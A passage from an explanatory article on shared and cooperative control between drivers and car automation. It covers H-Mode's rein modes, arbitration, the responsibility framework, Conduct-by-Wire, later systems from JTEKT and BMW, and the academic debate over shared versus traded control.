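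Unequal shares don't solve the problem either. If the middle of the car must be at least 1.5 metres from the middle of the barrier to clear it, every value of λ between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a crash. With λ at 0.2, the driver mostly gets their way, but the car misses the barrier by only 30 centimetres and is 1.2 metres from the middle of its lane. The "teeter-totter" that the 2003 memorandum considered would keep λ away from the middle of the range, but a car at 0.2 would still be too close to the barrier and too far from the middle of its lane.

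The driver and the automation therefore have to agree on a branch before they combine their steering. In the 2008 design, the automation generates possible actions, rates them and exchanges signals with the driver, and either side may change its preference. Once they have a common intention, they can divide the control movements between them in almost any proportion, because both are steering towards the same place and the average of their inputs also leads there.

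If time is short, a software component called the arbiter can decide. Flemisch and colleagues say it should be "equitable", which gives little guidance at a fork because the car can follow only one side's choice. A better criterion is how serious the consequences of each mistake would be. If both branches are open, taking the wrong one delays the trip by a few minutes, so the driver's choice should prevail. If the left branch is closed and the driver hasn't seen the sign, the automation has good reason to resist. The software can apply this criterion only if it correctly identifies which of the two situations it is in, and its map may be wrong.

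Designers often settle conflicts between the driver and the automation by letting the driver override it. Kelsch (2012), in *Arbitration between Driver and Automation*, called overriding "just the tip of the iceberg". It gives the driver the final decision, but a driver who hasn't noticed the conflict won't override the automation, and one who doesn't know why the automation resisted may be wrong to override it.

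The automation also has to detect that there is a conflict. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes a measure for a steering wheel that the driver and a motor turn together. For the driver it is

*w* = average of (*τ* × *v*) over a short time

where *τ* is the driver's turning force on the wheel and *v* is the car's sideways speed. The same formula with the motor's force gives a value for the automation. Each value is positive when that partner pushes in the direction in which the car is moving. If the car drifts left at 0.5 metres per second while the driver turns the wheel left with a force of 2 newton-metres and the motor turns it right with 1, the driver's value is +1 and the automation's is −0.5. The driver is leading and the automation is resisting.

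The measure works less well when the automation leads. Wada acknowledges that it is then difficult to distinguish a driver who is going along with the automation from one who is resisting it. This limitation matters because a driver who is resisting the steering but being overpowered most needs arbitration.

### Action tension

In 2010, Heesen and colleagues at DLR used "tension" for the growing urgency as a car approaches a slower one. Kelsch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) generalized the idea in *Using human-compatible reference values in design of cooperative dynamic human-machine systems*, defining action tension as a directed motivation towards a particular action.

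The idea comes from two psychologists. Kurt Lewin described people as moved by inner tensions, such as the hunger that drives someone to look for food. James Gibson described objects as offering actions, so that a tired person who sees a chair feels drawn to sit down. Similarly, when a driver is behind a slow lorry, the shrinking gap pushes the driver to brake, and an empty lane on the left pulls the driver towards overtaking. If a car fills that lane, the pull disappears but the push to brake remains.

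An ordinary measure of danger leaves out this direction. Time to collision, for example, is the distance to the lorry divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it, and it comes to the same number whether the left lane is free or not. Kelsch and colleagues wanted a quantity that also indicates what to do. They write it as

*T* = *f*(*H*, *M*, *V*, *E*, *T*₀)

where *H*, *M*, *V* and *E* are the states of the human, machine, vehicle and environment, and *T*₀ is the best level of tension. The formula only lists what tension depends on. The designer still has to supply the function *f*.

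For the approach to a slower vehicle, they started with 1 divided by the time to collision. For a car closing at 10 metres per second, this is 0.17 at a distance of 60 metres, 0.33 at 30 metres and 1 at 10 metres, so it rises slowly at first and steeply at the end. They divided the curve into five zones from "zero" to "max" and based the boundaries on how long people and machines take to respond, as in the 2010 design.

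This version loses some of the direction that was the point of the idea. The number is the same whether the left lane is free or blocked. Direction enters only when the designer decides which zone triggers advice to change lanes and which triggers the brakes.

Kelsch and colleagues tested the zones by having drivers in the middle lane of a simulated motorway react to a vehicle that suddenly appeared at different distances ahead. They report that drivers' sense of risk and of the need for help generally matched the zones, and that drivers understood the signals based on them. They publish only a sample of the answers and no statistical tests, so the result supports the rough order of the zones more than their exact boundaries.

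### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Arbitration settles what the car should do. In 2011 the researchers added a framework for a different problem, which is who may make a decision and who has to answer for it. It uses four terms:

- Ability is having the means and skill to perceive, choose and act. It includes having enough time.
- Authority is permission to act. A partner may have authority to steer, for example, without having authority to change who steers.
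- Control is actually influencing what happens.
- Responsibility is a duty that designers, companies and the law assign beforehand, and for which somebody has to answer afterwards.

The main rule is an order of size:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People shouldn't be held responsible for tasks they aren't allowed to do, or be allowed to do tasks they can't. For example, a small child crossing a road with a parent can't judge the traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and takes the blame if something goes wrong.

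Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and under its manual, the driver is responsible at all times. The sensors miss a stationary lorry until it is 45 metres ahead, and the car then sounds an alarm without braking. The driver has 1.5 seconds before the crash, so even a driver who reacts in 1.7 seconds hits the lorry before touching the brake.

The driver had full authority, because the car would have obeyed the brake pedal. But the driver was not in control when the alarm sounded and had too little time to regain control, so the driver's authority was greater than their ability. If a court follows the manual, it will hold the driver fully responsible even though the driver could do nothing.

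An engineer can repair this in two ways. One is to increase the driver's ability by warning earlier. With a reaction time of 1.7 seconds, the car covers 51 metres before the driver brakes, and at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared it needs another 56 metres to stop. The alarm therefore has to sound at least 107 metres from the lorry, and earlier for drivers who react more slowly. The other is to make the manufacturer responsible for that situation. A stricter warning in the manual would not increase the driver's ability or make the manufacturer responsible.

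The driver could have been watching the road and seen the lorry without an alarm. Carmakers rely on this argument for Level 2 systems. In the framework's terms, it depends on people keeping the ability to monitor, but Bainbridge's evidence suggests that they often lose it when they have to watch for long periods.

H-Mode's own descriptions contain a similar problem. In *Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles*, Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues (2017) write that in Secured Rein the automation has full control for a time but the driver has to observe the traffic. But a diagram in the same paper labels this mode "driver out of the loop". Two years later, Flemisch and colleagues put Secured Rein at SAE Levels 3 and 4, where the driver does not have to watch. H-Mode's designers had added the mode so that drivers could stop monitoring, but a driver who followed the 2017 text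 would still be responsible for it.

Designers sometimes break the order on purpose. The law required HAVEit to let drivers override an emergency manoeuvre even when they were too slow to handle the situation. Designers can use the framework to find such a mismatch, but not to measure anyone's ability or decide how much blame is fair. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later linked the four terms to autonomy and accountability.

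### Conduct-by-Wire: commanding instead of steering

In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver chooses a manoeuvre or sets a desired speed, and the automation does all the steering and braking. Flemisch and colleagues describe this division of roles as fixed and hierarchical. If the automation reaches its limits, the driver has to take over the steering and pedals.

The Darmstadt researchers first put the manoeuvres on a touch display in the middle of the steering wheel. Franz (2014), in *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen*, used driving simulators to compare this display with two alternatives. One recognised finger gestures on a surface in the armrest. The other, called pieDrive, showed the manoeuvres as a half-circle on the windscreen, and the driver selected one on a pad in the armrest without needing to look down at it.

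On simulated motorways, drivers made fewer input errors with the touch display but looked away from the road more than with the alternatives. Franz considered pieDrive the best of the three overall and developed it further for towns and country roads. In a longer study, it largely met the requirements he had set. The later version also let drivers move the car sideways within its lane in steps without steering, for example to get more room beside a lorry.

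The 2014 framework paper reports that the pilot studies of H-Mode and Conduct-by-Wire showed good performance and acceptance. But each group used its own prototypes, so these data can't show which concept is better. Good acceptance in a simulator is also weak evidence of what happens when the automation fails.

Pfromm (2016), in *Menschbezogener Umgang mit Systemstörungen bei teilautomatisierter manöverbasierter Fahrzeugführung*, tested that in a real car under controlled conditions. The car came from PRORETA 3, a Darmstadt project with the supplier Continental, and was a separate system based on the same idea of commanding manoeuvres. Pfromm started from the expectation that drivers who choose manoeuvres have to keep track of the traffic, and will therefore be readier to take over. He then made different functions fail:

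| What failed | Drivers who took over | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a traffic light | 100% | 1.7 s |
| Steering in a bend | 90% | 2.57 s |
| Steering on a straight road | 85% | 3.23 s |
| Slowing down for a speed limit | 45% | 3.3 s |

The drivers reacted fastest when the failure was most urgent, but when the steering failed, 10% to 15% didn't take over at all. Pfromm attributes this to the drivers trusting the system too much and knowing they were in an experiment. Most of those who didn't respond to the speed limit failure hadn't noticed it, and a request to take over improved the response.

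Drivers understood and could name their active tasks, such as entering manoeuvres, but they neglected monitoring. This weakens the argument for keeping drivers involved through commands alone. On a long straight road, the driver of a manoeuvre-based car may have nothing to command for several minutes and is only a supervisor during that time. Drivers still trusted the system afterwards and felt that they could control its failures.

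Loose Rein gives the driver something to do between manoeuvres, at least in bends. All five Loose Rein drivers in DLR's failure test stayed on the road, but the sample was small and they had an alarm, so their result can't be compared with Pfromm's percentages.

Conduct-by-Wire takes explicit commands, whereas H-Mode has to interpret a push. Conduct-by-Wire's fixed roles also leave less room for confusion about modes, and it needs no motorised stick. But its driver can't feel what the car is doing, and at the limits of the automation has to switch abruptly from issuing commands to making every movement of the wheel. H-Mode's driver can take back control gradually, but has to learn the forces and remember how much the automation is contributing.

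### Cooperation in layers

By the mid-2010s, researchers were using "shared control", "cooperative control", "human–machine cooperation" and several other terms for overlapping ideas. Flemisch, David Abbink of Delft and colleagues from Japan and France tried to organize them in a model in a 2016 paper, *Shared control is the sharp end of cooperation*, and extended the model in 2019.

Flemisch and colleagues explain shared control with the example of two people carrying a table. The two share control because both affect where the table goes. If a simple wagon replaces one of them, it carries some of the weight but controls nothing. If the wagon is a robot that senses obstacles and steers around them, the person and the robot share control. A third person who calls "turn around" is cooperating with the carriers without touching the table.

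The model has three layers for the task itself, which correspond to navigation, guidance and control in driving. Shared control in the usual sense happens at the lowest, the operational layer. In the model's metaphor, both partners hold a spear, with shared control as the tip and the rest of their cooperation as the shaft. Shared control can also occur without the rest of the cooperation, for example when two partners push the same steering wheel and neither knows what the other is trying to do.

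The 2019 version adds a fourth layer for communication about the cooperation itself. Squeezing the H-Mode stick to ask for Tight Rein belongs to this layer, because the squeeze changes how much of the work each partner does rather than where the car goes.

The driver and the automation can also divide control differently at each layer. With Ford's and Nissan's lane centring, they share the steering but negotiate little about manoeuvres. With Conduct-by-Wire, they negotiate manoeuvres but share little of the steering. H-Mode shares both steering and manoeuvres, and the driver can also change how control is divided. Flemisch and colleagues now put the human's share at about 80% in Tight Rein and 20% in Loose Rein.

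Such percentages alone are a poor measure of cooperation. In 2008 Flemisch and colleagues cited lane-keeping assistants that supplied about 80% of the steering force as an early example of cooperative control, because the driver had to add the rest and so stayed in the loop. The Honda system that Norman criticised had the same split, but he focused on the fact that it switched itself off when the driver stopped contributing.

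The layered model is mainly a way of classifying systems, and it doesn't predict which arrangement is safest. Flemisch and Abbink's team do make one testable claim, which is that when drivers return from supervising to steering, most of the delay comes from working out what is happening on the road rather than from moving their hands and feet back to the controls. Sharing the steering through touch should shorten this delay because the driver is already connected to what the automation is doing. If they are right, resting a hand on the stick would not by itself have produced the whole advantage of Loose Rein in DLR's failure test. They support the claim with research on driving in general and on haptic steering, not with a test of H-Mode.

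### Which principles need the horse?

None of the seven rules mentions a horse, and other examples illustrate them just as well. The people with the table, for example, share control and negotiate. Wada uses the layered framework to discuss steering assistance and reverse parking without referring to riding. *Learning from the best* (2018) studied couples walking hand in hand to find natural forms of arbitration. Two people who want to pass a lamp post on different sides face the same problem as the driver at the fork.

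The horse metaphor has more influence on how H-Mode applies the design principles than on the principles themselves. Outer compatibility requires signals that people can perceive, but it doesn't favour touch over sight, and Conduct-by-Wire relies mostly on sight. The reins inspired H-Mode's use of touch, its constant light contact and the names of its modes. The horse also suggests an unequal partnership in which the animal is faster and stronger but the rider normally has more authority. The term "electronic co-pilot" suggests two similar partners and may lead people to expect the machine to understand things as a human would.

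Flemisch and colleagues also call the metaphor a "seed crystal" around which a design team can form a common picture of the product, but nobody compared teams that used the metaphor with teams that didn't.

Experiments have tested few of the principles separately. Franz's comparison is one of the clearest tests of outer compatibility, because drivers gave the same kind of commands through three different interfaces. The comparison of grip and button in the H-Mode simulator isolated one way of changing the distribution of control and showed that grip force alone was unreliable. But DLR's failure test changed several things at once.

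Inner compatibility is harder to isolate, because changing how the automation plans usually also changes how well it drives. A fair test would keep the car's movements identical and vary only whether its plan came in units the driver recognised. The simplest test of arbitration would compare the same car at the same fork with and without a negotiation before the steering forces combine. DLR's record of Kelsch's talk mentions studies of arbitration strategies in simulators and a test vehicle, but lists the talk as unpublished.

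## 2017 to 2026: later systems, road tests and the case against sharing control

After the three-mode prototype, Flemisch's group at RWTH Aachen turned to the brief signals a rider uses to start a longer behaviour, such as a trot. In 2016 the group set out to find equivalents for a car in a project called Vorreiter (German for "pioneer", literally "one who rides ahead"). Its partners included Fraunhofer IAO in Stuttgart and the car parts supplier Valeo. The driver would make a short movement on the steering wheel, and the automation would change lanes, turn at a junction or leave the motorway. *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) reports the project's final test.

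The car constantly checks which manoeuvres are possible and shows them to the driver, for example as paths projected onto the road. The driver picks one with a gesture in the matching direction, and the car carries it out if it is safe and permitted. A gesture in the opposite direction cancels it. The team designed two sets of gestures. In one, the driver pushes or twists the wheel with some force. In the other, the driver strokes the rim, which Valeo had fitted with touch sensors. (Two earlier studies in virtual reality had compared strokes on a wheel with pushes on a side-stick.)

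Twenty-six people aged 19 to 64 spent about four hours each in a fixed simulator. They drove manually, then with each set of gestures at SAE Level 2, which required a hand on the wheel, and at Level 3/4, which didn't. They tried each system first without an explanation and then again after one.

The car handled most gestures correctly, and more than 75% of situations ended as they should have in every condition. When the car missed a gesture or refused it unnecessarily, the driver might miss an exit, which is safer than an unwanted manoeuvre. At Level 2, however, forward and backward strokes led to unintended manoeuvres relatively often.

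Level 2 caused trouble because drivers used the same wheel to steer and to gesture. If one hand rested on the rim while the other stroked it, the software could mistake this for a two-handed gesture. Some drivers twisted the wheel too gently to trigger a lane change and instead slowly steered the car into the next lane by hand. This couldn't happen at Level 3/4, because turning the wheel didn't directly steer the car.

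Loose Rein has the same difficulty, because its driver also steers and gives commands through one control. The Aachen drivers preferred either manual driving or Level 3/4, and they liked pushing and twisting at Level 3/4 more than driving manually. The 20 people who tried the three-mode prototype found the middle mode, Loose Rein, the most comfortable, but they were steering with an unfamiliar side-stick. The Vorreiter result was obtained with a steering wheel, which makes it more likely that the stick contributed to that preference.

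One result does support rein-like control. At both levels of automation, drivers preferred gestures that used force to those that used only a light touch.

### PAKoS and the gradual handover

The Munich institute that had developed H-Mode with DLR joined PAKoS, a project that ran from 2017 to 2019. The German research ministry funded it, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology coordinated it, and BMW and Bosch took part. *PAKoS* (Irmer, Mazewitsch and colleagues, 2020), one partner's final report, cites H-Mode as earlier research on how people and automation work together. The project is therefore directly linked to H-Mode through both the people and the literature, but the report doesn't present it as a new version of H-Mode.

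They thought the earlier work did not adjust to the individual driver. A commuter who meets the same roadworks every day can probably take over quickly, but someone driving relatives through unfamiliar country in a hired minibus may need longer. PAKoS built a "cooperation manager" that recognised the driver's state, kept a profile of the driver and adapted the handover to both.

Ludwig's dissertation from the project, *Automatisierte kooperative Transition einer Regelungsaufgabe zwischen Mensch und Maschine* (2020), deals with the few seconds in which control passes between the driver and the automation. Ludwig compared two direct handovers, in which the automation switches off as early or as late as possible, with three gradual ones. The simplest gradual version scales down the automation's steering. The most elaborate treats the handover as a differential game, a mathematical model in which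 the driver and the automation each steer to best meet their own objectives. Another version estimates from the driver's steering how far they have taken over and adjusts the automation to match.

Ludwig also compared direct and cooperative handovers in Munich's simulator, where drivers had to swerve around an obstacle after a request to take over. Ludwig's approach shares control only during the transition between modes in which either the driver or the automation steers alone, whereas H-Mode shares it for as long as the driver stays in Tight Rein or Loose Rein.

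### The steering system from EPFL and JTEKT

The Japanese steering supplier JTEKT took up shared control because of a practical problem. Good lane centring holds the steering wheel precisely at the angle the automation sets, so it corrects for a push from the driver much as it would for a gust of wind. The better the system holds its lane, the harder it is to steer against. Most systems therefore switch off when the driver pushes hard enough.

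Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), in *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, describe a way around this that needs only the sensors already found in mass-produced power steering:

1. A sensor measures the twist in a bar in the steering column, which shows how hard the driver is turning the wheel.
2. Software calculates how far that push would turn the wheel in a simplified model of the steering.
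3. The system adds this angle to the automation's angle, and the motor steers to the total.

In its simplest form, the model includes a virtual spring and damper that pull the wheel back towards the automation's angle. Leaving out power assistance, the steering angle once the wheel has settled is

*u* = *a* + *T*/*k*

where *a* is the automation's steering angle, *T* is the driver's turning force and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose the automation steers 5 degrees to the left, the driver pushes to the right with 2 newton-metres, and the spring's stiffness is 0.2 newton-metres per degree (all invented values). The push is worth 10 degrees, so the wheel ends up 5 degrees to the right. The driver feels the spring pulling left, which indicates where the automation is heading. If the driver lets go, the wheel returns to 5 degrees left.

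This differs from the formula with λ, where more influence for the driver means less for the automation. Here the automation's command always counts in full and the driver's is added to it, so there is nothing to switch off. But two opposite commands can still cancel out, as they do at a fork in the road.

Shoji and colleagues show a recording from a test car on a winding road with roadworks. The driver steered away from the works for about six seconds, while the wheel pulled gently back towards the car's automated path. The car followed that path accurately before and after. The recording shows the control working as designed in one example, but it is not a study of drivers.

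It also shows why the spring isn't enough. A driver steering around the roadworks has to hold the wheel against the spring the whole way past. If the driver lets go halfway, the car heads back to the path the driver was avoiding. Shoji and colleagues leave it to the software that plans the route and manoeuvres to return the car safely.

Nakade, who worked at JTEKT while studying for a doctorate at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, connected the steering to that planning. The developers explain the larger system in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (2023). It has three functions:

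- **Interaction** lets the driver and the automation steer at the same time.
- **Arbitration** changes how the automation responds to the driver's push. It takes account of where the driver is trying to go and how stiffly their arms resist.
- **Inclusion** feeds the driver's intention into the automation's planning, so that the car can work out a new path.

With inclusion, the automation can plan a path further from the roadworks, so the driver no longer has to steer against the old one. The three-mode H-Mode prototype did something similar by treating a push on the stick as a request for a new position in the lane.

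The types of interaction include collaboration, in which the automation helps the driver towards the driver's goal, and competition, in which the two pursue opposing goals. They compete, for example, when the driver starts to change lanes and the automation resists to avoid a collision. IO+'s *Like horse and rider* reports that the system chooses between collaboration and competition based on the road situation. But by their own account, the developers assumed this choice had already been made and studied how the driver and automation could then steer together. Their research therefore did not cover the difficult judgement of whether the driver is making a mistake.

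Several drivers tested the system in a real vehicle, and the developers concluded that it allowed smooth collaborative steering with less effort. This is useful evidence that shared steering can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't show whether drivers stay more attentive, which was much of the reason for building the system. Robert Fuchs of JTEKT, quoted by IO+, says that people who only monitor a system "lose the ability to respond". Testing whether shared steering prevents this would require a failure, or at least a surprise, and a comparison with ordinary lane centring.

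Nakade called the horse and rider a good metaphor for the system, and the developers write that they were trying to reproduce it. According to the ETH Board's *Autonomous steering system keeps human drivers engaged*, Nakade's principle was that automation should adapt to drivers "and not vice versa". The system therefore descends from the H-Metaphor, but hardly from H-Mode, since it has neither a side-stick nor the rein modes. Shoji and colleagues do cite the 2016 paper on shared control by Flemisch, Abbink and others, using it to separate steering from manoeuvres and navigation.

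JTEKT also saw a use for shared steering when the automation asks the driver to take over. Shared steering could start at once, letting the driver get a feel for the car before switching the automation off. If the driver did nothing, the car would carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The virtual spring could also prevent injuries when the car swerves by itself. A driver with an arm through the wheel would feel only the spring's force, not the motor's full force, though the car would then swerve less than planned.

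### Should control be shared at all?

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate that the three Dutch researchers had held in front of students for about ten years. Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter attacks it, and Petermeijer looks for a middle position. They concentrate on steering wheels and pedals that push back while staying coupled to the car, so the debate covers a narrower idea than H-Mode.

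Abbink argues that the arrangement that works for airline pilots is wrong for drivers, who are amateurs and may have very little time to react. In Abbink's view, drivers who can feel what the automation is doing can learn its limits and correct it without switching it off, and the horse is a suitable metaphor for this relationship. De Winter replies that riding is difficult and has a high rate of injury and death, and that the metaphor contains no instructions for building anything. The first point is mostly a joke, but the second is fair, because engineers had to work out for themselves how hard the stick should push and what a tight grip should mean.

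The main evidence for Abbink's position comes from tests of automation failures, including DLR's early test, in which drivers using Loose Rein stayed on the road and those using full automation did not. De Winter objects that just before a curve is about the worst possible time to lose all the sensors, and asks how often this happens. A design that does better in a rare failure could still cause more crashes overall if it does worse in common situations. Abbink also calls the failure silent, but DLR's drivers heard a warning, so the test is weaker evidence about whether drivers notice a failure than that description suggests.

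In ordinary driving the benefits look small. De Winter cites a simulator study on a narrow road in which drivers were on average 8.7 centimetres from the middle of the lane without help and 7.4 centimetres with shared steering. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h rather than 105.7. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the steering forces at high speed, but de Winter would rather use a speed limiter. Abbink answers that shared control is meant to keep drivers able to catch the automation's mistakes, and that better lane keeping was never its main purpose.

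Abbink and De Winter also disagree about whether shared control keeps drivers aware and skilled. Abbink expects drivers who steer continuously to lose less of their skill. De Winter points to research which found that physically guiding people's movements doesn't help them learn and may hinder them. He also notes that a driver who follows the automation's path feels almost no force, and so can't tell from the wheel whether the system is on. H-Mode has this weakness too, because its modes may feel similar on a straight road. Neither side has a long-term study that compares drivers' skills under the two arrangements.

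De Winter's objection about conflicts is easier for H-Mode to answer. If the automation plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, a simple shared steering system produces opposing forces, which annoy the driver. H-Mode is designed to settle on the manoeuvre before sharing the steering. But this requires the automation to recognise what the driver wants, and de Winter argues that no such prediction can be perfect. The Vorreiter software, for example, missed intended lane changes when drivers twisted the wheel too gently.

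His strongest evidence concerns emergencies. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the car had to steer around a pedestrian, and in some runs it deliberately steered into oncoming traffic to imitate a fault. From these results, de Winter estimates what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right in 990 and dangerously wrong in 10:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
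|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

Only 10 of the emergencies involve a fault, so at least 45 of the 55 collisions with strong guidance, and 218 of the 228 with weak guidance, must occur while the automation is steering correctly. In those cases the driver either pushed the wrong way or added too little. The 99% reliability is de Winter's assumption, but the calculation shows how a slow or mistaken driver can cause collisions when there is no time to negotiate with the automation.

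Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act only briefly, they do something humans can't do well, and nobody relies on them to drive. De Winter accuses him of removing the counterexample. The dispute matters less for H-Mode, because its designers had already built a three-mode prototype that disconnected the driver at the highest level of danger and braked or swerved by itself.

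Petermeijer reports an experiment much like the case of the driver who wants more room beside a lorry. On a test track, a car drove close past a parked car under either traded or shared control, using the same steering software for both. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. With shared control, drivers could move the car over while the automation stayed on, but they felt the wheel push back. Both could be annoying, but the drivers preferred sharing. This is some of the best support for shared control, since the drivers were in a real car and only the way of interacting changed. However, the experiment measured preference in one situation, and Petermeijer adds that there is little evidence that sharing keeps people mentally engaged. After long use, a driver might have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else.

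Petermeijer proposes choosing the form of control according to how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, where the car can warn well ahead or stop safely by itself, traded control is better. In moderately complex traffic, where the automation may fail without much notice, the driver should share control. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to do everything. The curves he draws for this are hypotheses, and they will shift as automation improves.

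Abbink draws a similar boundary based on responsibility. He would use traded control once the manufacturer takes responsibility for the automation, and shared control while the driver is responsible for its failures. H-Mode already uses shared control in Loose Rein and traded control in Secured Rein. De Winter's arguments therefore count mainly against using Loose Rein where Secured Rein would be safe. How often Secured Rein would be safe depends on the automation, which has been improving.

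### Cars on sale in 2025 and 2026

JTEKT developed its system into a product called Pairdriver. On its product page, *Teaming up with your car*, the company promises guidance or resistance depending on the traffic and the driver's state. In *Outlook for Steering Technology in a Period of Major Changes in Mobility*, Naito (2025) still describes Pairdriver as under development and mentions plans to adapt the force to each driver. Adjusting the force might suit people with weak hands, but anyone who borrows the car would have to learn a different feel.

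Toyota's new RAV4 is the first mass-produced car to use JTEKT's Pairdriver software. According to JTEKT's *Pairdriver Contributes to Enhanced Safety in Toyota's New RAV4*, the software becomes active only when the car steers to avoid an emergency. RAV4 drivers therefore don't get the continuous contact that made the comparison with reins apt. The software has reached customers in the situation where the case for sharing control is weakest, though its virtual spring may well be useful there.

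BMW has gone further in everyday driving with Symbiotic Drive, a set of functions in its iX3. According to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, the driver can steer or brake lightly without switching off the assistance. BMW's British website also lists gentle acceleration. The company says the iX3 is the first car with this kind of braking, while the steering function is also available in other BMWs. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist already kept steering when the driver moved the car within its lane.

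BMW Group's *Symbiotic Drive*, part of its report for 2025, explains that the car recognises the driver's intention from their steering and gaze. Gaze could help with H-Mode's problem of telling a deliberate move to the right from an inattentive drift, because a driver who has just looked to the right probably meant to move that way.

With the assistance on, the iX3 resembles Loose Rein, but it treats the driver's input differently:

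| | Loose Rein (three-mode prototype) | BMW iX3 |
|---|---|---|
| After light steering | The automation holds the new position in the lane | The assistance takes over again |
| After a gentle change of speed | The automation holds the new speed | After gentle braking, the car returns to its earlier speed |
| Changing lanes | The driver pushes the control | On motorways the car can suggest it, and the driver confirms with a glance in the mirror |
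| Hands | Light grip | Can come off on motorways, at up to 130 km/h |
| Firm input | A tight grip leads to Tight Rein | A firm press on the brake switches the assistance off |

The last entry for the iX3 comes from BMWBlog, an independent site. H-Mode treats the driver's input as a new target, whereas BMW's system mostly treats it as a temporary exception. Each assumption will sometimes be wrong. If a BMW driver brakes gently because the whole street feels too narrow for the set speed, the car will accelerate again. An H-Mode car may stay fast after its driver speeds up to pass a lorry. BMW's choice is easier to predict because the set speed changes only when the driver changes it.

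The lane change resembles NASA's holding pattern, which the automation proposed and the pilot accepted. A glance takes less effort than a gesture, and a driver who looks in the mirror has also done part of the safety check. But drivers look in mirrors for other reasons too, so some may confirm a suggestion without meaning to.

Tight Rein has a rough counterpart in BMW's lane keeping. BMW Group says the system warns or steers only if the car is leaving its lane unintentionally or a collision is imminent. It does not intervene in a manoeuvre that the driver has started deliberately, as shown by the indicator, the steering or a look over the shoulder, unless it predicts danger. This is closer to NASA's Tight Rein than to DLR's, which gently guided the driver all the time.

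The hands-off motorway function is a Level 2 system, so the driver still has to watch the road, which is the supervisory role that Bainbridge criticised. It is therefore not Secured Rein. Mercedes-Benz came closer with a Level 3 system that de Winter and colleagues describe. On certain stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h, it let drivers read the news and gave them ten seconds' notice before they had to take over.

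BMW took part in PAKoS alongside the Munich institute, so some of its engineers probably knew about H-Mode. But BMW doesn't mention H-Mode or horses in its descriptions of Symbiotic Drive, and engineers could easily have come up with the idea of letting the driver nudge a lane-centring system independently. Neither BMW nor JTEKT describes a car that has the three rein modes or changes modes when the driver squeezes the wheel.

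BMW gives no figures on whether Symbiotic Drive keeps drivers more attentive. There is even less road evidence for the full H-Mode concept. The NASA experiments, DLR's failure test and Aachen's trial of the three-mode car all took place in simulators, and in 2022 Herzberger and colleagues still listed a study in real traffic as future work. Vorreiter had built a car for such a study. It was a road version of the theatre technique, with a human driver behind a half-mirror playing the automation.
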